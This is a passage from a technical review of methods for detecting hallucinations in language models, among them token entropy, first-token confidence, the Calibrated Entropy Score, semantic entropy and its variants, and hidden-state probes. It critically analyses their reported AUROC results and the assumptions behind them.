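*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) has the same weakness, because it compares the first hallucinated token with random positions in correct responses. In models that reason about images, entropy rose by an average of 0.245 nats at the first hallucinated token and fell sharply at the next. At the random positions, it rose by only 0.012 nats.

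*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between the first tokens of right and wrong answers. When Llama-3.1 8B answered trivia questions, entropy was highest at the first answer token and then dropped sharply, which the paper says one would expect in any answer. However, first-token entropy alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as mean entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second or third token did much worse. First-token entropy therefore carries information about correctness, at least in short answers.

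Some evidence also supports the idea that a model becomes certain again while its text is still wrong. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured the entropy of several models after an error began, and how far their predictions diverged from those of a reference. Both rose at the first wrong token. Entropy then lost half of its excess within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens, while the divergence took 2.5 to 3.1 tokens.

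Entropy falls back this quickly when the first wrong token largely determines the rest, as "Ernest" does, but an error made up of several independent guesses can have a spike at each one. For example, if a model has no information about a person's birthday, its entropy can be as high as 2.48 nats at the month (twelve options) and 3.43 nats at the day (31 options), because choosing March doesn't narrow down the day.

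Differences in writing style can make the spikes look more informative than they are. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 nats at the start of 1,136 hallucinated spans. It also paired hallucinated text with correct text answering the same query. The entropy difference was 0.295 nats when the two texts came from different models but only 0.090 when they came from the same model, so much of the larger difference reflects which model wrote the text. The same-model comparison is closer to the task of monitoring a single model.

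### First-token confidence

If the first token of a short answer carries most of the signal, it might replace repeated sampling. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all in their instruction-tuned versions. They generated one answer per question by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. At the first content-bearing token, they took the 100 highest probabilities, rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed the entropy $H$. First-token confidence is

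$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. An even split between two tokens gives 0.85, because 0.693 is small compared with ln 100, or 4.605, and an even split between ten gives 0.5. The scale doesn't affect the AUROC, but the score isn't a probability of being right, and a user who read 0.85 as an 85% chance would be badly misled.

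The software finds the first content-bearing token by skipping spaces, punctuation and literal prefixes such as "Answer" at the start of the answer. If nothing remains, it uses the first token. The rule would not skip "It's" or "The", so in "It's Paris" it would measure the entropy at "It". Gabriel and Wang avoid most such cases by prompting the model to use as few words as possible and give no explanations, so the method depends on the model following that instruction.

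They used 1,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and 1,000 from TriviaQA. For comparison, they drew ten more answers to each question at temperature 0.7. Agreement by meaning was the share of these ten answers that another model judged equivalent to the greedy answer, and agreement by wording was the share that matched it as text after minor clean-up. The table gives the AUROC averaged across the three models.

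| | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement by meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement by wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence scored higher than agreement by meaning in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang say it matches agreement rather than beats it. About two-fifths of the average advantage comes from Mistral on PopQA, where the gap was 0.067. For Qwen on TriviaQA, stated confidence did slightly better than either method (0.774, against 0.772 for the first token).

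The sampling settings probably put agreement at a disadvantage. Suppose the two possible first tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.7 raises the likelier token's probability to 0.958. Gabriel and Wang also used nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.95, which then removes the other token if the software applies the temperature first, as is usual. All ten samples would start with the same token, while first-token confidence would still reflect the other token and fall to 0.93. Ten samples can also produce only eleven levels of agreement, so many right and wrong answers tie. Gabriel and Wang describe their AUROC values as untuned, and a test at temperature 1 without nucleus sampling would be fairer.

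Gabriel and Wang also checked whether agreement adds anything to the first-token score. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021. They conclude that the first token already captures most of what agreement measures. However, that gain is nearly as large as the first token's average lead over agreement (0.027), so it's hard to dismiss the gain as negligible while counting the lead as an advantage. The strongest argument for the first token is that it needs one answer instead of eleven and no second model to compare meanings.

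Gabriel and Wang limit their claims to short factual answers in English from models that have no documents to consult. They don't expect the score to catch falsehoods to which the model assigns high probability. They didn't test larger models, long texts, cut-offs other than 100 tokens, or competing single-answer scores such as sequence likelihood. A Qwen model graded all the answers, which could have favoured Qwen.

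First-token entropy can also miss uncertainty when rival answers begin with the same token. In the earlier example, if the model starts with "KRAS" whether it goes on to name G12C or G12D, the first token has an entropy of 0.02 nats and a confidence of 0.996, even though the model is equally likely to give either answer.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, use the entropies of the whole answer. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) starts from a reference distribution. They collect answers that a judge, such as another language model, has marked correct, and pool the entropies of all their tokens. The function $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of these entropies that are at most $z$, so it converts an entropy into a percentile. For a new answer with mean entropy $\bar h$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$,

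$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

The eight-token Sotorasib answer has a mean token entropy of 0.104 and a maximum of 0.693. If 70% of the reference tokens are at or below the mean and 92% are at or below the maximum, the answer's CES is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.92}$, or 0.80. The mean responds to a general rise in entropy and the maximum to a single spike.

Villani and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the answer's entropies come from the reference distribution, and the test rejects it, flagging the answer as a hallucination, when CES exceeds a threshold. They prove that both kinds of error, false alarms and misses, become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. For a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, a reference mean of $\mu_0$ and a threshold set at a mean of $\mu$, the false-alarm rate is at most

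$$\exp\!\left(\frac{-2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

This guarantee is almost useless for answers of ordinary length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a threshold 0.1 nats above the reference mean, the formula guarantees a false-alarm rate below 5% only for answers of about 20,000 tokens or more. With a threshold 0.5 nats above the mean, the minimum is still about 800 tokens. The answers in their datasets had median lengths of 4 to 15 tokens.

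The proof also assumes that an answer's token entropies are independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues support this with a weak median correlation of 0.061 between neighbouring entropies, and with the finding that 80% of answers fall within the range expected of independent draws. But for a ten-token answer that range runs from −0.62 to 0.62, so many dependent sequences would also fall within it. The finding that entropy peaks at the first token of an answer also conflicts with the assumption that all positions share one distribution.

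Their experiments covered ten models, including four from OpenAI, on eight question-answering and arithmetic datasets. In 72 of the 80 model-dataset combinations, token entropies differed significantly between correct and hallucinated answers, but the difference was small. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions had a median of 0.10.

After subtracting each group's mean, they found significant differences in all 80 combinations, which they take as evidence that shape carries information beyond the mean. The result may largely be an artefact of the subtraction. If half the tokens in both groups have an entropy near zero and the group means are 0.3 and 0.4, the subtraction moves those tokens to about −0.3 in one group and −0.4 in the other, creating a large difference where there was none. This might explain why they found more significant differences after subtracting the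 means than before.

The extra information made little difference to error detection. The median AUROC was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for mean entropy. CES did better more often than not, but usually by a small margin. Perplexity had the same AUROC as mean entropy, to three decimals, in all 80 combinations. The two are defined differently, so the software probably computed one from the other, and the comparison tests one rival method instead of two.

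CES does better against methods that need ten samples. Its average rank among 17 methods was 6.29, close to the best (6.16). It beat semantic entropy in 72% of the combinations, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking depends heavily on the model. P(True) beat CES on seven of the eight datasets with GPT-4o-mini but lost to it on all eight with Llama-3-8B.

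Villani and colleagues also report error rates of 30% to 40% for answers of about ten tokens, and below 0.1% for 1,000 tokens. The second figure comes from artificial sequences, which they made by drawing entropies at random from pools of correct and hallucinated answers. In a real 1,000-token text, an error may occupy only six or eight tokens, and the rest would look like the reference.

### Whether CES is calibrated

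"Calibrated" in the name means that entropies are converted into percentiles of a reference distribution. This is meant to make scores comparable across models and tasks, but it only partly succeeds, because the maximum grows with answer length even when the answer is correct. If token entropies were independent, the maximum would fall on average at the 91st percentile for a correct ten-token answer and at the 99th for a correct 100-token answer. A threshold chosen on short answers would therefore produce too many false alarms on long ones.

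The reference also matters less than its name suggests. When Villani and colleagues replaced half of it with tokens from hallucinated answers, the median AUROC went from 0.6531 to 0.6533. They present this as robustness to bad labels. It is, but it also means that knowing which answers were correct adds almost nothing to the ranking. For the same reason, building the reference from the same answers on which they measured AUROC probably did little harm.

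CES is not calibrated in the sense of confidence matching accuracy. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean the answer has an 80% chance of being wrong, or of being right. At best, a well-chosen threshold controls the share of correct answers that the test flags. But a user wants to know what share of flagged answers are wrong, which also depends on how often the model errs.

In their experiments, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 4% to 78%. If a threshold flags 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, about 8% of the flagged answers are errors when 4% of all answers are wrong, and about 88% are errors when 78% are wrong.

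## Semantic entropy from repeated answers

Semantic entropy excludes the differences in wording that inflate token entropy, but calculating it requires several answers to the same question. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published its current form in *Nature* in 2024.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The software first draws about ten answers at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues then group answers by meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The target is KRAS G12C" entails "The target is a form of KRAS", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they go into separate groups.

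The entailment test has to include the question. "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but on its own it isn't a statement and entails nothing.

A language model makes these judgements. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa-large, a relatively small model trained to recognise entailment, as well as general-purpose models. For sentence-length answers they chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters. The software takes the answers in order and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer joins the group it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none.

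### From groups to an entropy

The discrete version of semantic entropy only counts answers. If group $i$ contains $n_i$ of the $n$ answers,

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} \ln \frac{n_i}{n}$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.802 nats, or about 2.2 effective answers. If all ten are worded differently and the software counts each wording as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.303 nats.

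The standard version also uses token probabilities. It scores each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which adjusts for length, and adds up the scores in each group. It then divides each group's sum by the total so that the shares add up to 1. If the seven answers score 0.8 each, the two score 0.5 each and the last scores 0.4, the sums are 5.6, 1.0 and 0.4. The shares become 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, and the entropy falls to 0.620 nats.

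This weighting can count likely answers twice, because the model produces them more often and each copy carries more weight. However, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the weighted and discrete versions give nearly identical distributions on average. Farquhar and colleagues also report similar performance for both, and acknowledge that averaging over length has little theoretical justification. The discrete version is therefore a reasonable choice even when token probabilities are available.

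### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the five datasets supplied 400 test questions, and together they covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. The models answered each question in one sentence, and GPT-4 compared each model's best attempt with a reference answer. The table gives the average over the 30 combinations of dataset and model.

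| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Naive entropy treats every wording as a separate answer. In this version of P(True), the model saw its own sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples before judging its main answer. Embedding regression is a probe trained on labelled questions. Semantic entropy used no labelled examples. Its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

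The tests favoured the kind of error that semantic entropy detects. Some of the datasets normally supply a passage containing the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues left these passages out because the models made too few mistakes with them. The AUROC therefore applies to questions that models answer from memory, where guesses are common.

These AUROC values cover every wrong answer, including errors that a model repeats under every seed, which the method isn't meant to catch. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers that are confabulations, $A_c$ the AUROC for those alone, and $A_o$ the AUROC for the other errors. Then

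$$A = w A_c + (1 - w) A_o$$

If 70% of the errors were confabulations and semantic entropy ranked the other errors no better than chance, an overall AUROC of 0.790 would imply an AUROC of 0.914 for confabulations alone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

The bound holds as long as confabulations are easier to detect than other errors, which is nearly true by definition. The lower figure is still the relevant one for users, because they don't know in advance which kind of error an answer might contain.

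Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations are a main category of error, because embedding regression did worse than semantic entropy even though it can detect other kinds of error. This evidence is weaker, since the regression had only 400 training questions per dataset and may have done badly for lack of data.

### Checking claims in a biography

Grouping whole paragraphs doesn't work well, because two paragraphs can agree on most points and differ on one. If a biography makes five independent claims and each comes out the usual way 90% of the time, only 59% of sampled biographies will contain the usual version of all five. Resampling one sentence at a time can change the topic. The new sentence may describe the person's family where the original described their career, and this difference doesn't indicate whether the original was true.

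Farquhar and colleagues instead turn each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could have answered.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software computes the discrete semantic entropy over the three answers plus the original claim.
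5. The average over the six questions becomes the claim's score.

For example, a claim that someone was born in Leeds might lead to the question "In which city was she born?" If two new answers are Leeds and one is York, the four answers, including the original claim, split 3 to 1 and the entropy is 0.562 nats. If the answers to the other five questions all agree with the claim, its score, the average over the six questions, is 0.094. One disagreement has little effect on this average, so a poorly chosen question can hide a real error. Farquhar and colleagues say the procedure's mistakes came mainly from the difficulty of writing good questions.

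"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than an adapted P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Once more than 20% of the claims had been rejected, P(True) gave slightly better accuracy on the rest. The test is small, though. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of about 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 even if all claims are independent, and claims from the same biography aren't.

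GPT-4 also sometimes replied that the information was unavailable. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided", Farquhar and colleagues set that question's entropy to the maximum. Without this rule, a question that always got such a reply would have had low entropy, which the method treats as a sign of certainty. Part of the method's success on biographies may therefore come from recognising refusals rather than from measuring entropy.

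### Groups that are too fine or too coarse

The right grouping depends on what the question asks for. Llama 2 70B was asked when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. One sampled answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the software put the answers in two groups. The entropy over these three answers is 0.637 nats, although they don't conflict. Semantic entropy wrongly predicted a confabulation in this case, while naive entropy didn't.

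The opposite mistake, grouping different answers together, hides disagreement. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe how the software once treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. They recommend checking actual examples before relying on the method in a product.

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would have grouped the BSkyB answers together. But it can also group contradictory answers. If the first answer is "1998", both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998" will match it.

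The order of the answers would then change the result. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 May 1998" contradicts it and starts a new group. The same three answers therefore have an entropy of zero in one order and 0.637 nats in another. The strict rule's result can also depend on order when the language model judges A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C.

### What ten samples miss

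Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The true entropy is 0.500 nats, but 10.7% of the time ten samples will all give the more likely answer, making the estimate zero. With five samples, which Farquhar and colleagues call plenty, this happens 32.8% of the time. The average discrete estimate is 0.443 nats with ten samples and 0.380 with five.

Sampling settings can make agreement even more likely. Farquhar and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.9, which can exclude a less likely answer, as in Gabriel and Wang's tests. An excluded answer won't appear however many samples are drawn.

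McCabe and colleagues measured the underestimate by drawing 100 answers per question from five models with up to 12 billion parameters and treating the resulting semantic entropy as the true value. Estimates from ten answers were too low on average. The version with token probabilities also gave estimates that were too low, because it too leaves out meanings that don't appear in the sample.

Their correction borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If one answer in ten has a meaning that appears only once in the sample, the estimated probability that the next answer will have a new meaning is also about one in ten. For the 7, 2 and 1 split, the three observed meanings therefore cover an estimated 90% of the probability. The Chao-Shen estimator reduces their shares to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09 and gives extra weight to rare meanings, which a small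 sample could easily have missed. With the adjusted shares $q_i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{q_i \ln q_i}{1 - (1 - q_i)^n}$$

This raises the entropy from 0.802 to 1.004 nats. McCabe and colleagues' own version adjusts the shares using an estimate of the total number of meanings. With ten samples, it had the lowest squared error against the 100-sample values for all five models on all four datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45.

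A correction based on counts can't help when all ten answers agree, because no meaning then appears only once. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general, so a correction that reduces the bias may increase the variance. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a method that instead changes the sampling, by steering the model towards answers with different meanings.

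Underestimating semantic entropy matters most when a system compares the estimate with a fixed threshold. It matters less for ranking answers, since the bias affects right and wrong answers alike. When McCabe and colleagues tested how well various scores detected wrong answers, estimates of the number of meanings did better than every direct estimate of semantic entropy.

### Degrees of similarity

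Several later methods avoid the decision of whether two answers belong together. Nikitin and colleagues proposed Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) in 2024, which records how similar each pair of answers is in a matrix. After scaling the matrix so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, it computes

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

If similarity is always 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares, so the 7, 2 and 1 split again gives 0.802 nats. Partial similarity gives values in between. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.325 nats, whereas hard grouping would give 0 if it put them in the same group and 0.693 if it separated them.

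*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) introduced a simpler score called SNNE, which needs no eigenvalues. With $f_{ij}$ as the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$ and $\tau$ as a scale setting,

$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \ln \sum_j e^{f_{ij}/\tau}$$

An answer with many close neighbours lowers the score. If pairs from different groups contribute nothing and pairs from the same group all contribute equally, SNNE equals the discrete semantic entropy minus a constant, so it ranks questions in the same order. In the BSkyB case, if each pair of identical answers contributes 1 to the inner sum and each pairing of the year with the full date contributes 0.8, SNNE is 0.094 nats when put on the same scale as semantic entropy, which is 0.637 nats.

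These scores have settings that semantic entropy doesn't, and choosing them well may require labelled examples. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, the three best methods at finding wrong answers were KLE and two estimates of the number of meanings, one of them their own. SNNE came sixth, so a finer measure of similarity doesn't necessarily detect wrong answers better.

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let each answer belong partly to several groups and replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order. Higher orders give more weight to the most common meaning. For three meanings with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, order 2 gives 0.616 nats. As the order rises without limit, the value approaches 0.357 (−ln 0.7), which depends only on the largest share. Li and Du report that, with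 few samples, their estimates are more stable than those from assigning each answer to a single group. However, they compute the memberships from eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary, so results could depend on the software unless it fixes a sign convention.

### Cost

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the method takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Part of that computation goes to comparing the answers. If ten answers all agree, the software makes nine comparisons, which require 18 entailment checks because each comparison runs in both directions. If all ten differ, it makes 45 comparisons, which require up to 90 checks. The method therefore uses the most computation on the questions where it is most likely to flag a possible error.

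Semantic entropy takes much more computation for long texts. The biographies contained about seven claims each. With six questions per claim and three answers per question, one biography needs almost 130 extra answers. A probe that predicts semantic entropy from hidden states avoids this sampling.

Comparisons of detectors should also consider how much computation each one needs. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets and found that gathering evidence, such as extra samples, often took most of the computation. A small advantage over a score that needs only one answer may not justify ten times the computation.

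### How grading affects the results

In many studies of error detection, researchers decide whether an answer is right by comparing its words with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, and researchers often mark an answer wrong if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" shares one of its six words and scores 0.286, so this rule marks it wrong.

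The rule inflates the scores of detectors that assign higher uncertainty to longer answers. Suppose 50 answers are long and 50 are short, and half of each group are right. Length then does not predict correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects all 25 long right answers, its measured AUROC rises to 0.83.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, while errors that correlate with the uncertainty score favour or penalise particular methods. When they compared seven ways of grading, the ranking of eight uncertainty methods changed with the grader. Language models used as judges were among the graders that agreed best with people on 450 answers, and they were the least affected by answer length.

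*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the scores of individual detectors depend on how answers are graded. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question-answering datasets, grading the answers first with ROUGE-L and then with GPT-4o-mini. For Mistral on Google search questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower value. Semantic entropy was the most stable method. Its average AUROC went from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama.

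The *Nature* result doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4 graded the sentence-length answers. It could have a related one, since grouping and grading both use a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Overly strict judgements could raise the entropy of a correct answer and also cause it to be marked wrong, which would make the method look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues checked the grading against human judgements, so the effect is probably small.

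*The Illusion of Progress* also argues that answer length alone can rival complex detectors. The table gives average AUROC, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, for models shown five example answers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

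Average length performed nearly as well as semantic entropy, but beat it on only one of the six combinations of model and dataset and tied on another. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and semantic entropy correlated with length at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. Longer answers have more details that can differ between samples, so strict grouping may put them in separate groups more often.

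Santilli and colleagues found that answer length did much worse, ranking last among the methods they tested when a language model judged correctness. The two studies used different sets of models and questions, so length may be informative only in some settings. A study of a new detector should still report length as a baseline, because measuring it takes almost no effort.

### Results on other models and questions

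Semantic entropy does much worse in some newer tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, compared with 0.825 for the best run of its detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features. This is weak evidence against semantic entropy, because the paper is promoting its own detector and using only the best run makes that detector look better.

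*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that semantic entropy ranked answers in the wrong direction, with higher scores for right answers than for wrong ones. The test used five samples per question and 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A simpler measure of agreement between samples still ranked answers in the right direction, with an AUROC of 0.638, so the problem may lie in the step that groups answers by meaning. Another possible cause is that error rates differed by a factor of 37 between subjects. If the subject with the fewest errors also had the most questions with several good answers, combining the subjects could reverse the ranking even if it was correct within each one.

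Post-training can also remove the variation that the method needs. In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026), an independent researcher, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on these questions is exactly 0.5. When Liu grouped answers by entailment, semantic entropy's AUROC on a set of 200 questions was only about 0.51.

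The 40% figure comes from grouping answers by shared word pairs, and grouping by sentence embeddings raised it to 79%. The figure also varies greatly between models. In Liu's comparisons, 28.5% of questions had a single group for Qwen3-14B after post-training and 1.0% for its base model, but only 0.5% did for Tulu-3, which is also post-trained. Semantic entropy may therefore not work on a new model even if it worked on an older one.

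Li and colleagues similarly conclude that how well a detector works depends on both the task and the model. For short factual questions, the results in *Nature* and *The Illusion of Progress* suggest an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for models whose answers vary when they lack the relevant knowledge. Few of the later tests include large models, so the AUROC to expect for current commercial models is less clear.

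Semantic entropy remains a standard baseline, but it is no longer clearly the best choice. First-token confidence and the Calibrated Entropy Score achieve similar AUROC from a single short answer, and KLE and estimates of the number of meanings can do better with the same ten samples. Discrete semantic entropy is still useful when a model's token probabilities are unavailable, because it needs only the text of the answers and a second model to compare them.

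## Reading uncertainty from hidden states before the answer

A probe that reads hidden states can give a warning as soon as the model has processed the prompt, whereas semantic entropy can be computed only after the model has finished all the sampled answers.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 hidden states per token, counting the input to the first layer, with 2,048 numbers in each. A token's hidden states can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so researchers usually read the state at the last token of the prompt, the only one that can reflect the whole question.

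A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To train the probe, a researcher stores $h$ for many questions, lets the model answer them, and labels each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Logistic regression then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make these labels most probable. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 0.85 for a new question, the probe's confidence is 0.70. The model computes $h$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

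A probe with 2,048 weights can usually fit any labels on 2,000 questions perfectly, even random ones, so only its results on new questions can show whether it has found a real pattern. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reduces each hidden state to 16 numbers before fitting, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns. It also notes that a successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

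### P(IK), the probability that the model knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability of "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1 and used each answer as a separate example, labelled right or wrong. If 21 of the 30 are right, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.7 for that question. P(IK) is therefore a capability confidence, a forecast of how often the model will succeed.

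Kadavath and colleagues added a small output, called a value head, that predicts P(IK) at the last token of the question. They also fine-tuned the rest of the model, so their results don't show that a simple probe could have found the same information in the original hidden states.

When trained only on trivia, P(IK) still helped to separate the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't in arithmetic, story completion and programming, but its values were poorly calibrated on those tasks. P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The largest model's P(IK) for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

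P(IK) could reflect how hard a question is for models in general rather than what a particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model predicted its own successes better, but the differences were small.

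They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did (AUROC 0.863 for both), while A predicted B's slightly less well than B did (0.846 versus 0.872). P(IK) therefore mostly measures general difficulty, which another model can judge about as well. This is still useful for a warning, but it is weaker evidence that a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

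### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, which removes the need for an answer key. They generated one answer per question by greedy decoding and stored its hidden states, then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their discrete semantic entropy. To turn these entropies into labels, they chose the threshold $\gamma$ that minimises

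$$\sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the average entropies on either side. For five questions with entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.4 and 1.6, the best threshold lies between 0.3 and 1.4, where the sum is 0.08. With a threshold just below 0.3, the sum would be 0.98. Logistic regression then gives the probability that a new question has high entropy.

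Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. The AUROC for telling high from low semantic entropy at the end of short answers was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and later layers usually did better. The AUROC was only slightly lower at the end of the prompt. A small difference makes sense because semantic entropy is a property of the question rather than of any particular answer. It also fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which a base model that answers directly can predict the distribution of its own answers.

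These values measure how well the probes predict entropy, and predicting errors is harder. Suppose half of a model's questions have high entropy, and the model gets 60% of those wrong but only 20% of the others. A probe that identified every high-entropy question would have an AUROC of 1 for entropy but only 0.71 for errors. It would miss every low-entropy error, just as semantic entropy itself does.

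Kossen and colleagues report error prediction for short answers only from hidden states at the end of the answer. On questions like those in training, entropy probes and probes trained on correctness differed by less than 0.03 AUROC on average. On kinds of questions absent from training, entropy probes did better in all six settings, by 0.022 to 0.105 AUROC. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples was more accurate than either kind of probe.

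One explanation is that a correctness probe learns shortcuts that don't carry over to a new dataset, such as which subjects a model is bad at. Entropy probes can learn shortcuts too. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the entropy probe did very well even when reading hidden states from early layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no questions, which have fewer possible answers and so usually lower entropy. The probe could do well by recognising them.

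Another test added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had not been trained with such passages. This is better evidence than a high AUROC on one dataset, because the questions stay the same and only the information available to the model changes.

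### Predicting errors in mathematics and code

Newer work predicts errors directly from the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so the study first subtracted the linear effect of prompt length from each number in the hidden state. This correction doesn't remove any nonlinear effect of length or other clues, such as the topic.

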